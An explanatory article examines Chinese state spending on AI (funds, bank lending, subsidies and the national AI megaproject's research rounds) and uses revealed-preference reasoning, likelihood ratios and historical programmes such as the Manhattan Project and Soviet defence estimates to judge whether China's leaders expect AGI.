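# What China's state spending on AI shows about whether its leaders expect AGI

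## Who spends public money on AI in China, and in what forms

The Chinese government has treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since 2017. On 20 July of that year, according to the policy database Global Trade Alert, the State Council (China's cabinet) released a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Ministries, provinces, state banks and state-owned companies have since put money into research, chip factories, start-ups and data centres. Chinese leaders seldom say in public how far they expect the technology to go, so analysts examine the spending for signs of whether they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

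If Beijing isn't spending on AI to reach AGI, the usual explanation is that it wants roughly what it wanted from electric cars: more productive factories and more valuable products to sell. A 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that the Party is pursuing both goals, having written AGI into its plans for modernisation, and that it treats frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through industry as two halves of one policy. If so, the state should be funding both frontier research and industrial adoption.

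Much of the money buys compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training is best done on many chips working together in one place. Inference, which is running the finished model for users, can be spread over many sites. A data centre's design therefore gives some hint of its purpose.

The main dates are these:

- **September 2014:** The state founds the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, to finance the chip industry.
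- **July 2017:** The State Council publishes the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- **2022:** The government launches "eastern data, western computing", a programme that steers data centres towards western provinces with ample renewable power.
- **May 2024:** The third phase of the chip fund, Big Fund III, opens with 344 billion yuan of registered capital.
- **January 2025:** The National AI Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund) opens with 60.06 billion yuan.
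- **2026:** The computing network becomes one of six national infrastructure networks in the five-year plan for 2026–2030.

At mid-2026 exchange rates, 100 billion yuan is a little under 15 billion US dollars.

### The spenders

The Communist Party's leadership decides which technologies to prioritise and leaves most of the spending to others. Xi Jinping has centralised that power. According to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), the leadership turned several leading groups into standing Party commissions in 2018. In 2023 it added a Central Science and Technology Commission and a Central Financial Commission, which sit above the ministries. The State Council turns the Party's priorities into plans and must approve any national investment fund that draws on the central budget.

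The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, oversees infrastructure programmes, including the computing network. Its influence on AI policy grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that a weak economy made growth a higher priority than political control in this period. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), created in 2008, writes roadmaps for particular industries and set up the national AI fund with the Ministry of Finance.

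The finance ministry manages the budget and holds shares for the state. It is the largest shareholder in Big Fund III, with about 17 per cent, according to Zou's *商业银行首度亮相!六大行出资1140亿元入股大基金三期*, a report for the financial news service Cailian Press. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 plan in its first years. Later reforms moved much of the applied work to MIIT and left the science ministry with basic research.

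Local governments carry out most of this policy, for their own reasons. A provincial planning office answers to the provincial government more than to the NDRC, and officials still win promotion largely through visible economic activity. DiPippo and colleagues describe the result as duplication and waste. Xi complained in 2025 that officials everywhere propose the same few projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing these. A local AI project may therefore reflect a mayor's career interests more than anyone's view of AGI.

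The big state commercial banks, such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, make most loans to companies, and six of them have also held shares in the chip fund since 2024. The state policy banks, such as the China Development Bank, exist to finance government priorities and lend mostly for large infrastructure. The three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run the networks and build their own data centres. China Mobile also helped found the 2014 chip fund.

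### The forms of money, and who bears the loss

The simplest form is a budget appropriation, such as a ministry's grant to a laboratory. The laboratory does not repay the grant, so taxpayers lose the whole sum if the research fails. Published budget totals usually cover far more than AI. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists 1.24 trillion yuan of budget money among the sources of AI finance for 2025, but that figure is the state's spending on all science and technology.

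The state uses equity funds to buy shares in companies instead of giving them grants. Most are guidance funds, in which a government puts in the first money, chooses the industries, and hopes that other investors will follow. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* explains that the government's share comes from tax revenue and land sales, and that state-owned companies and banks also contribute. If a company in the portfolio fails, the fund's investors share the loss in proportion to their stakes or on terms they agreed. The General Office of the State Council (2025) requires funds to treat all investors fairly in sharing losses. It also asks evaluators to tolerate normal investment risk and not to judge a fund by one bad project or year.

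"Social capital" is the official term for the outside money that a fund attracts. It covers everything beyond government budgets, including investment by state-owned companies and state banks, so a fund that has "attracted social capital" may have raised that money from other parts of the state. This is common. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021.

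Investors also often pass their losses back to the company. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back an investor's stake with interest if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain one, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. DiPippo and colleagues cite research that found similar terms in more than half of local guidance funds. These terms make the equity close to a loan, which suits a firm with a product nearly ready for sale much better than one doing long, uncertain research.

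When a state telecom company builds a data centre, it pays from its own revenue and borrowing, so the spending does not appear in the government budget. If the project fails, the company's profits fall, and the state, as controlling owner, bears the loss along with any private shareholders. Published figures often combine this money with private money. For example, China Banking News reports an estimate of 490 billion yuan of AI investment in 2025 by a group of companies that includes the three state telecom firms and private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

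Bank lending is different again because the borrower has to repay the money. If the borrower does, the only public cost is the discount on the interest rate. That discount can still be large. DiPippo and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that cheap borrowing was worth more than 2 per cent of revenue in 2023 to the Chinese firms in the OECD's database, across all the industries it covers. This was by far the largest kind of support the OECD measured for them. If the borrower defaults, the loss falls on the bank, whose main owner is the state.

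Local subsidies include cash grants, cheap land, discounted electricity and vouchers. China Daily (2025) describes an "AI voucher" scheme in which the government uses money from bonds to lower what companies pay for computing power and other AI services. The issuing government bears the cost of a used voucher whether or not the firm's product works. When a city sells land cheaply, it gives up revenue. Cash subsidies have been shrinking as local finances tighten. Non-financial companies listed on China's stock exchanges reported about 240 billion yuan in such subsidies in 2022 and about 182 billion in 2025. Those figures cover far more than AI and leave out unlisted firms, so they show the direction of policy better than its size.

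Some of the largest investment figures in Chinese plans consist mostly of money that no government will spend. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesperson said that the country's computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, and that computing relies "mainly on enterprise investment" (Xinhua, *China’s computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) likewise reports that government bonds and policy banks will mainly pay for things like flood control, while power, computing and communications depend on companies investing for profit. "Enterprise" covers both state-owned and private firms. Where the investor is private, its shareholders and lenders bear any losses, and the state contributes a target and perhaps some help with land or power.

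### What a headline figure counts

Registered capital is the amount that the shareholders of a company or fund have undertaken to contribute, and paid-in capital is what they have paid so far. The two can differ widely, as Big Fund III shows. Six state banks pledged 114 billion of its 344 billion yuan. Liu and Ma (2024) report in *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund* that the four largest have ten years to pay, and Zou reports the same limit for all six. Spread evenly over ten years, the six banks' pledge comes to 11.4 billion yuan a year.

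Even a fund's registered capital can be uncertain. For the 2014 chip fund, Liu and Ma give 138.7 billion yuan, while Zou, working from a company database, gives 98.72 billion. The most likely explanation is that the fund took in more money after it first registered, since DiPippo and colleagues describe the larger number as the amount it raised.

An announced sum is looser still. It may be a target that nobody has yet promised to meet. Money counts as disbursed only when it leaves the fund or the ministry and reaches a company, a laboratory or a building site. For guidance funds as a whole, in all industries, the gap runs to trillions of yuan:

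- CSET's *In & Out of China*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the funds' target size at 12.84 trillion yuan in 2022 and the amount they had raised at 6.51 trillion.
- Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, gives a target of 12.19 trillion for the end of 2023, but only about 4.5 trillion under management in mid-2024.
- DiPippo and colleagues write of more than 13 trillion in commitments by 2025, of which the funds had invested roughly half.

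These counts do not cover exactly the same funds, and what DiPippo and colleagues call commitments seems close to what the other two call targets. All three show that a large part of the announced money had not arrived. DiPippo and colleagues also cite a study of 1,849 guidance funds with worse results. By 2021, only 26 per cent of those funds had reached their target size, and only about a third had made any investments.

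Reports can also give several sizes for the same fund. The NDRC and the finance ministry launched the national venture capital guidance fund in 2025. Wang describes it as a 100 billion yuan fund that aims to mobilise a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) values each of its three regional funds at over 50 billion yuan, whereas Wang gives their registered capital as roughly 30 to 47 billion each. A policy-bank financing scheme from the same year provides 500 billion yuan, but Caixin Global's *Beijing Bets on New Policy Tool to Bolster Emerging Sector Investment* (2025) relays analysts' predictions that it could unlock up to 5 trillion. Of the 500 billion, 150 billion comes from the agricultural policy bank and is largely for rural infrastructure.

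Adding funds together can count the same money twice. Zhang (2025) reports that the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan came from Big Fund III, so that money is already included in Big Fund III's 344 billion. Some figures that look like spending are targets for the size of an industry, such as the 100 billion yuan that Liaoning province announced for AI by 2027.

In an invented example, a province announces a 100 billion yuan plan to build data centres over five years. The central budget gives 5 billion. The province adds 10 billion from its own bonds, and a guidance fund promises another 10 billion. A state telecom company intends to invest 20 billion, state banks offer 35 billion in loans, and officials hope private cloud companies will bring the last 20 billion. A newspaper could accurately describe this as a 100 billion yuan plan, as 80 billion of state-linked finance, as 15 billion of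 direct government money, or as 5 billion from the central budget. Two years later, only 30 billion may have been paid out, 3 billion of it from the central budget. If the data centres then stand empty, the central budget loses that 3 billion immediately and could lose more later if the banks or the telecom company need rescuing.

Estimates for the whole economy face the same difficulty, because China does not publish a detailed breakdown of its budget by economic function. DiPippo and colleagues compare two estimates of its industrial policy spending, which covers support for all industries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, conservatively estimated that this spending was at least 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2019. The International Monetary Fund estimated about 4 per cent for 2023. The years differ, but most of the gap arises because the IMF put a higher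 value on cheap credit and land, and assumed that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones.

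## How spending can show what leaders expect

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose when choosing means giving something up. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that economists then relied on "utility", the satisfaction people get from goods, which most of them thought nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to work from observed choices alone. Suppose a shopper can afford either a crate of apples or a crate of oranges and takes the oranges. If prices change and she can still afford either one, she won't switch to the apples if her choices are consistent. After watching enough purchases at different prices, an economist can predict some of what she would buy at prices she hasn't faced.

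Unlike Samuelson's shopper, who knows what she is buying, a government that pays for AI research doesn't know what the research will produce, so its choice depends on what it expects as well as on what it wants. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who saw her eat it without knowing about her mistake would conclude that she loves wasabi.

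Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, discusses an economics experiment in which one player receives a sum of money, say 100 dollars, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Many people offer an even split, which experimenters have taken as a sign that they care about fairness. But a purely selfish player will also offer 50 dollars if she thinks the chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to half. If she thinks even a tiny offer has a 50 per cent chance, her best offer is 25 dollars. Manski combines two sets of aims with three sets of expectations, and four of the six resulting players offer exactly half, so an observer can't tell from that offer alone which kind of player made it.

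Limits on the supply of chips also make it harder to infer leaders' beliefs from spending. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China was racing to AGI. Both accepted that China had no cluster of 100,000 AI chips like those in the United States. The believer blamed American export controls. The sceptic replied that China lacked conviction, since it had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small sites. Small clusters are consistent with both explanations, so an analyst can infer belief from them only after establishing what the leaders wanted and how many suitable chips they could get.

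Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, so that they only have to work out their preferences. Analysts of Chinese AI policy have to do the reverse and assume what leaders want in order to work out what they expect. Manski suggests asking people directly how likely they think an event is. Nobody can ask the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, and its public statements are a poor substitute. In spring 2023 it called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* soon explained the phrase in the second, more modest sense.

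Some philosophers object to revealed preference. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, calls the notion unclear and says economists should abandon it. Beck rejects the view that a preference is just a pattern of choices. These objections matter less for the study of state budgets, which relies only on the weaker claim that choices are evidence of what someone wants and believes.

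### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

Three hypotheses cover most of what analysts suspect about China's leaders. The first is an AGI race, in which the leaders expect AGI soon and want China to have it first. The second is industrial upgrading, in which they see AI as a tool for raising productivity and moving industry to more valuable products. The third is a hedge, in which they think AGI is possible but unlikely and spend some money on it so that China won't be helpless if it arrives.

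Leaders may spend heavily on AI as a hedge, even if they think AGI is unlikely. If a leader puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 5 per cent and believes that coming second would cost China 20 trillion yuan, the expected loss is 1 trillion yuan. A leader who puts the chance at 50 per cent but the damage at only 2 trillion faces the same expected loss, and would pay as much to avoid it. The size of a budget is therefore weak evidence of what leaders believe until someone estimates the stakes as they see them, and the form of the spending can be better evidence.

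| | AGI race | Industrial upgrading | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentration or dispersal** | Most money and chips go to a few labs and very large sites | Money goes to many provinces, industries and firms | Mostly dispersed, with a few well-funded labs |
| **Frontier training or general access** | Large clusters reserved for training the most capable models | Cheap computing for many users, much of it for inference | General access, plus enough training capacity to stay near the frontier |
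| **Speed** | Urgent, with high tolerance for waste | The pace of five-year plans and customer demand | Steady, with room to speed up |
| **Willingness to import chips** | High: the best chips available, from any country | Lower: some loss of performance is acceptable if it helps domestic chipmakers | Some imports while domestic supply grows |
| **Priority over other sectors** | Other programmes lose money to AI | AI is one favoured industry among several | A modest but protected share |
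| **Secrecy** | The most advanced work is hidden | Publicity, to attract investors and users | Mostly open, perhaps with some closed research |

These are tendencies, and some are open to dispute, especially the row on chip imports. A government that expects AGI in two years should want every good chip it can buy. If it expects AGI in ten years and an American embargo in three, it might limit imports now to force its own chipmakers to improve. The race hypothesis therefore needs a rough date for AGI to predict anything about imports.

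Spending on chip factories does little to show which of the three hypotheses is right, because all three predict it. ChinaTalk's sceptic makes the same point about Big Fund III, arguing that ordinary economic or military concerns could justify it.

### How much each piece of evidence should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio above one favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below one favours the second, and a ratio of one favours neither.

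To use the ratio, an analyst turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method and are not estimates of what China's leaders believe. An analyst considers only the race and upgrading hypotheses, and starts by giving the race hypothesis a 20 per cent chance. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The government then announces a large computing plan. The analyst thinks such a plan is 90 per cent likely if the leaders are racing and 70 per cent likely if they want industrial upgrading. She multiplies the odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, 0.9 ÷ 0.7 or about 1.29, which raises them to about 0.32. To convert the odds back into a probability, she divides 0.32 by 1.32 and gets about 24 per cent. The probability rises by only about four points because she thought the plan was likely under either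 hypothesis.

Next, the government limits imports of foreign chips. She thinks this is 20 per cent likely under the race hypothesis and 60 per cent likely under the upgrading hypothesis, so the ratio is one-third. The odds of a race fall to about 0.11, a probability of about 10 per cent. The import limits are stronger evidence than the computing plan because their likelihood differs more between the two hypotheses.

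Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter:

| Assumption changed | Chance of a race after the computing plan | Chance after the import limits as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 10% |
| Starting probability is 50% instead of 20% | 56% | 30% |
| Upgrading makes the computing plan only 30% likely | 43% | 20% |
| A race makes import limits 40% likely | 24% | 18% |
| Import limits are 60% likely in a race and 40% likely under upgrading | 24% | 33% |

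In the last row, the analyst decides that a racing government would fear an embargo, so the same import limits now raise the probability of a race. In the second row, someone who agrees with her about every piece of evidence is three times as confident of a race as she is, only because he started with a higher probability.

Multiplying ratios is also unsafe when the same evidence is counted twice. If the analyst counted the import limits once for the rule and again for an order enforcing it, she would arrive at about 3 per cent without having learned anything new. Big Fund III and the national AI fund overlap, so she could easily make the same mistake by treating them as separate evidence.

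Including the hedge makes the result less clear-cut. Suppose the starting probabilities are 15 per cent for a race, 60 per cent for upgrading and 25 per cent for a hedge, and that a hedging government would announce the computing plan with 80 per cent probability and the import limits with 50 per cent. The analyst multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by its two likelihoods, then scales the three results to sum to 100 per cent. The probability of a race falls to about 7 per cent, that of upgrading rises to about 66 per cent, and that of a hedge rises only to 26 per cent. The same evidence can count heavily against a race and still leave open whether the leaders take AGI seriously.

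### Whose belief the money reveals

Samuelson's shopper decides for herself and spends her own money, but in China many separate bodies spend on AI. ChinaTalk concludes that asking whether "China" is racing wrongly treats the country as a single actor, since some start-up founders want AGI while policymakers mostly want practical results.

After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry, MIIT, included AGI in a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI initiatives, and the details focused on uses such as healthcare and urban management. A provincial official who puts "AGI" in a plan may only be repeating a phrase the leadership has recently used.

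State bank funding makes leaders' expectations even harder to infer. In January 2025, Bank of China announced a five-year, 1 trillion yuan programme that covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that state banks avoid risk and prefer mature technologies.

In the worked example, independent motives push the likelihood ratio towards one. If provinces and companies would have produced a large computing plan with 90 per cent probability under either hypothesis, the plan's likelihood ratio is one and the analyst's estimate stays at 20 per cent. The import limits alone then lower it to about 8 per cent. A national rule on imports is better evidence of what the leadership thinks, because local officials can't make one. An order that takes money from another national priority, or makes provinces give up their chips to a single site, is also better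 evidence.

Even top leaders may disagree with one another. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies 1958-1972* describes a split over China's nuclear weapons programme, which Mao Zedong's faction judged by ideology and Liu Shaoqi's by economic costs and benefits. Spending on the bomb shows which faction prevailed, but not that the other had changed its mind.

### What earlier state programmes cost

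Past national projects give some idea of how much a state spends when its leaders badly want a particular technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the American projects to build an atomic bomb and land people on the Moon with the energy research that followed the 1970s oil shocks.

| Programme | Total cost, in 2008 dollars | Length in budget years | Share of US GDP in peak year | Share of federal spending in peak year |
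|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Energy research | $118 billion | 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Energy research cost the most in total, yet it looks least like a race. The spending was spread over 35 years and several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private companies had to want the results. President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", but annual spending never exceeded about 0.1 per cent of GDP. Spending on industrial upgrading should look roughly like this. An observer who looked only at the total, or only at the speech, would have overestimated the effort's urgency.

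The Manhattan Project and Apollo both peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, but different beliefs lay behind them. American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and because they were unsure which method would work, they paid for both uranium and plutonium plants. They funded Apollo to beat the Soviet Union in space, which did not require believing that reaching the Moon would transform the economy. A Chinese AI programme of 0.4 per cent of GDP would therefore show great determination, but not whether AGI was the reason for it. In an economy of 140 trillion yuan, roughly China's size in 2025, that share would be 560 billion yuan a year.

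Spending can also lag behind a leader's decision. President Franklin Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb in December 1942, but the project's spending peaked in the 1946 budget year. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project eventually cost $2.2 billion in the money of the time. Anyone judging Roosevelt's intentions from the first year's accounts would have badly underestimated them, and most of Congress couldn't see those accounts.

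China has its own precedent in "two bombs, one satellite", the official name for its early nuclear, missile and space programmes. Shanghai Jiao Tong University dates the first atomic bomb test to October 1964, the first hydrogen bomb dropped from the air to June 1967 and the first satellite to April 1970. It credits the scientists with succeeding quickly and with relatively little money. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes government guidelines from July 1958 that called for concentrating people, materials and money on nuclear weapons and putting other projects second. A poor country can put a project first without spending much, so the order to put other projects second is better evidence of resolve than the total spent.

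Reliable figures for the nuclear programme's share of China's output are hard to find. The CIA's declassified paper *Cost of the Program* estimates that China's military and related spending may have been about 10 per cent of gross national product (a measure close to GDP). That figure covers the whole military, so it is at best an upper limit for the nuclear programme. Xi Jinping has praised this style of mobilisation in general terms, but ChinaTalk found no sign by early 2025 that he had applied it to AGI.

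### How American estimates of Soviet spending went wrong

For four decades, American intelligence tried to infer the secretive Soviet government's intentions from its economy. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren quotes a 1951 paper by Max Millikan, who ran the agency's economic research. Millikan listed working out an enemy's intentions among the purposes of the research, because he thought economic behaviour was likely to reveal them.

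Spending can sometimes show whether leaders mean what they say. After Stalin died in 1953, Soviet leaders promised to favour consumers, and officials in Washington wondered whether they meant it. The CIA concluded that they did and that growth in military spending would drop sharply. Its later estimates showed that military spending actually fell.

The CIA did much worse at estimating the total burden of defence. Until May 1976 it thought that defence took less than 8 per cent of Soviet GNP, but it then raised the figure to between 11 and 13 per cent. Its estimate of defence spending in 1975 rose from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion. Noren reports that about 90 per cent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and little from the discovery of larger programmes. The CIA had counted the weapons fairly well but had underestimated what the Soviet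 Union gave up to build them, and revealed preference depends on that sacrifice. Similarly, an analyst could count China's data centres correctly and still misjudge their cost to the state, because local governments provide cheap land and electricity.

The choice of prices could change the estimate of the Soviet military burden even when analysts had made no mistakes. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts Soviet military spending at about 8 per cent of GNP in rouble prices and 11 per cent in dollar prices. Noren's later series, in 1982 roubles, gives 14 to 16 per cent throughout 1960 to 1990. A US Department of Defense document (1975) favoured a range of 10 to 20 per cent and criticised analysts for neglecting how Soviet decision-makers themselves saw the cost. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, from the same year, also treats the leaders' view of the burden as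 a partly political question, separate from its economic size.

Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in about 1975, but the CIA kept predicting that total military spending would rise by 4 to 5 per cent a year. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* gives that as the average growth rate for 1967 to 1977, a period long enough to hide a recent slowdown. In 1981 a study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising to support the weapons programmes under way, and that Soviet leaders seemed to intend this. The CIA didn't publish a correction until 1983, and Noren says it met a lot of resistance from senior CIA officials and the Pentagon while President Ronald Reagan was building up American forces.

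Even with better figures, the analysts couldn't say why purchases had levelled off. They suggested technical delays, shortages of energy and raw materials, and perhaps a decision by the leadership to spend less. In a later draft that the CIA never issued, analysts judged that planners had probably built the slowdown into the five-year plan for 1976–80. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Noren still listed the question among those for historians to answer.

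## Research budgets: the national AI megaproject and state institutes

Research budgets are a promising place to look for evidence that China's leaders expect AGI. A state has ordinary reasons to pay for chip factories and data centres, because many customers want what they produce. Research on general intelligence, however, may earn little until it succeeds. The central government's best-documented programme is the AI megaproject, officially called "New Generation Artificial Intelligence". The science ministry launched it in 2018 to carry out the State Council's 2017 plan.

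### How the megaproject distributes money

Each round begins with a guideline that lists research tasks and the results expected from them. The first was the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, whose 16 tasks ranged from new kinds of neural network to robots for precision assembly. Universities, institutes and companies form teams and compete for the tasks. In the 2021 round, teams first submitted an outline of about 3,000 characters and then a full application (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021). Most projects could include up to ten organisations and had three to five years to finish.

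The ministry picks one team for most tasks. Under its 2020 application guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, and in the next two rounds, it can fund two teams for a first stage if the two best applications score about equally and take clearly different technical approaches. It then assesses their progress and decides how to support them further.

Teams working outside basic theory usually have to find matching money. A team that receives 10 million yuan from the central government must raise at least another 10 million at a ratio of 1:1, or at least 40 million at 4:1. At 4:1, the central government pays no more than a fifth of the cost. The ministry encourages teams to seek matching money from companies and local governments, so some of it may also be public.

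The ratios have changed from round to round. In its *2021年度项目申报指南*, the ministry asked for a 4:1 ratio on only two tasks, both in farming. In its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, it asked for no extra money from theorists, scientists using AI on major research problems, or lawyers studying how to regulate AI.

| Round | Central money planned | Tasks | Minimum matching money |
|---|---|---|---|
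| 2018 | 870 million yuan | 16 | None stated for theory; 1:1 for common technologies; 2:1 for sensing and chips |
| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | None stated for theory; 1:1 for sensing and chips; 2:1 for everything else |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | None stated for theory; 4:1 for two farming tasks; 2:1 for everything else |
| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | None for theory, one science task and a study of AI law; 2:1 for everything else |
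| 2026, first public batch | Not published | 6 | 4:1 for every task |

The four rounds with published sums total about 2.44 billion yuan. If every project took four years, then even with all four rounds running at once, the central government would have spent about 610 million yuan a year. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, China would be spending about 560 billion yuan a year, roughly 900 times as much. Even if every project had raised four yuan in matching money for each central yuan, the four rounds would have totaled only about 12 billion yuan.

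These sums are also plans, and the ministry may have paid out less. At a press conference in May 2020, ministry official Qin Yong put the investment in the first two batches of projects at 1 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China invests big in developing new generation AI-techs* (2020). The sums in the 2018 and 2020 guidelines total 1.43 billion yuan. If Qin meant those two rounds, the ministry may not yet have awarded all the money for the second.

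The programme is a small part of what China spends on AI research. CSET estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that public spending on AI research and development came to a few billion dollars in 2018. That year's entire megaproject round was worth about 130 million dollars, which teams would spend over several years. CSET also thought the public money probably leaned towards applied research and development, as Chinese research spending generally does.

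No guideline gives a budget for the whole programme, and public evidence of rounds in 2023 and 2024 is hard to find, but the programme did continue. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) invited applications that November, and the next round opened in June 2026. Neither round named a sum. The 2.44 billion yuan therefore covers the first years of the programme, and these documents don't show whether the budget has since grown.

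### How much of the work concerns general intelligence

The table below sorts the tasks in the 2018 and 2026 rounds by main purpose. A task counts as general intelligence only if its stated goal is AI that can handle most kinds of cognitive work. The project numbers are the maximum the organisers said they would fund.

| Main purpose | 2018 tasks | 2018 projects | 2026 tasks | 2026 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
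| General intelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic theory | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips and software | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Applications | 6 | 12 | 4 | 41 |
| Total | 16 | 39 | 6 | 43 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The ministry listed the six applied tasks from 2018 under "common technologies", but they count as applications here because applicants had to name a use and a measurable level of performance. Two of the 2026 tasks build scientific datasets and could just as well count as software, though moving them would not change the first row.

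On a more generous reading, about three of the 2018 tasks involve general intelligence. One sought systems that keep learning as their surroundings change, another sought causal reasoning backed by common sense, and a third included a method for moving from "directed" to "general" reasoning. Any AGI would need these abilities, but so would other capable systems, such as a good factory robot. The consultation draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, went slightly further and asked for "general-purpose" perceptual intelligence. The ministry changed the word to "adaptive" in the final version and gave no reason.

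In 2020 the ministry put more emphasis on imitating the brain. Two of the five theory tasks drew on neuroscience, and each could support up to four projects. One was for neural networks modelled on real brain circuits, which might learn from far fewer labelled examples. The other was for spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. Another theory task covered language understanding, including general-purpose language models. The same round paid for systems to mark school exams, inspect factory products for flaws and translate from Kazakh, Thai and other languages into Chinese. A year later the ministry wanted a service that would automatically diagnose animal diseases and cover at least 400 million chickens and 20 million pigs.

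The 2022 funding round came closest to making general intelligence an explicit goal. The science ministry set aside 40 million yuan, about 8 per cent of the total, for up to eight projects led by young scientists. Their field included theories and algorithms for "more general" AI, but also new chip designs and ways to make AI safe and trustworthy, so general AI itself may have received much less.

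The same guideline included a task on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data so that people can adapt them to many uses. The ministry issued the guideline in August 2022, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ministry wanted methods for training models with at least 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on clusters of about a thousand machines with Chinese chips. Up to eight teams would work for a year and take the same test, and the best would get further support.

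Chinese officials and their advisers had thus noticed the technology behind today's leading AI systems before most of the world had, but they put little money into it. The ministry gave no figure for the task, but an average share of the round would be about 29 million yuan. Eight teams splitting that equally would get under 4 million each, or about 11 million with the minimum matching money. A team could develop training methods with that, but it couldn't compete for long with companies building the largest models.

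### The new name and the 2026 round

By 2025 the government had begun calling the programme a National Science and Technology Major Project. Under rules from the Ministry of Science and Technology (2017) and two other government bodies, such projects are the top priority in China's scientific development, and the Party centre and the State Council approve them. But *关于组织申报重点新材料研发及应用国家科技重大专项（科技创新2030重大项目）2025年度项目（公开竞争类）的通知* (2025), a call for research on new materials, also uses the new title, alongside the old one. The change looks like a general reorganisation of large research programmes, so it is weak evidence of any special decision about AGI.

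The science minister, Yin Hejun, described the thinking behind that reorganisation in a Party magazine article, *优化重大科技创新组织机制* (2025). Yin called for closer coordination among ministries and between Beijing and the provinces, so that large groups of researchers could work together on national problems. Yin also wrote that AI had opened a new stage in scientific research.

Both ideas appear in the 2026 round. The programme now has its own office, which wrote the *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. The overall aims are for China to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications, become the world's main centre of AI innovation, build a complete AI industry, use AI more widely in the economy, society and defence, and establish a system of laws and ethical rules. AGI is not among the aims. The abbreviation "AGI4S", presumably "AGI for science", appears once, without explanation,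 in a performance target for data storage.

All six tasks support the use of AI in science, and they fall into four directions:

- **A system for scientific discovery across disciplines.** One task funds up to 18 projects to build AI agents for science. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps towards a goal.
- **A platform for scientific data.** Ten projects will clean and label data, one in each of ten disciplines, and up to ten more will collect new data from large research facilities.
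- **A computing platform that joins supercomputers with AI computing.** One project covers storage, and one covers software that lets the same program run on different Chinese chips.
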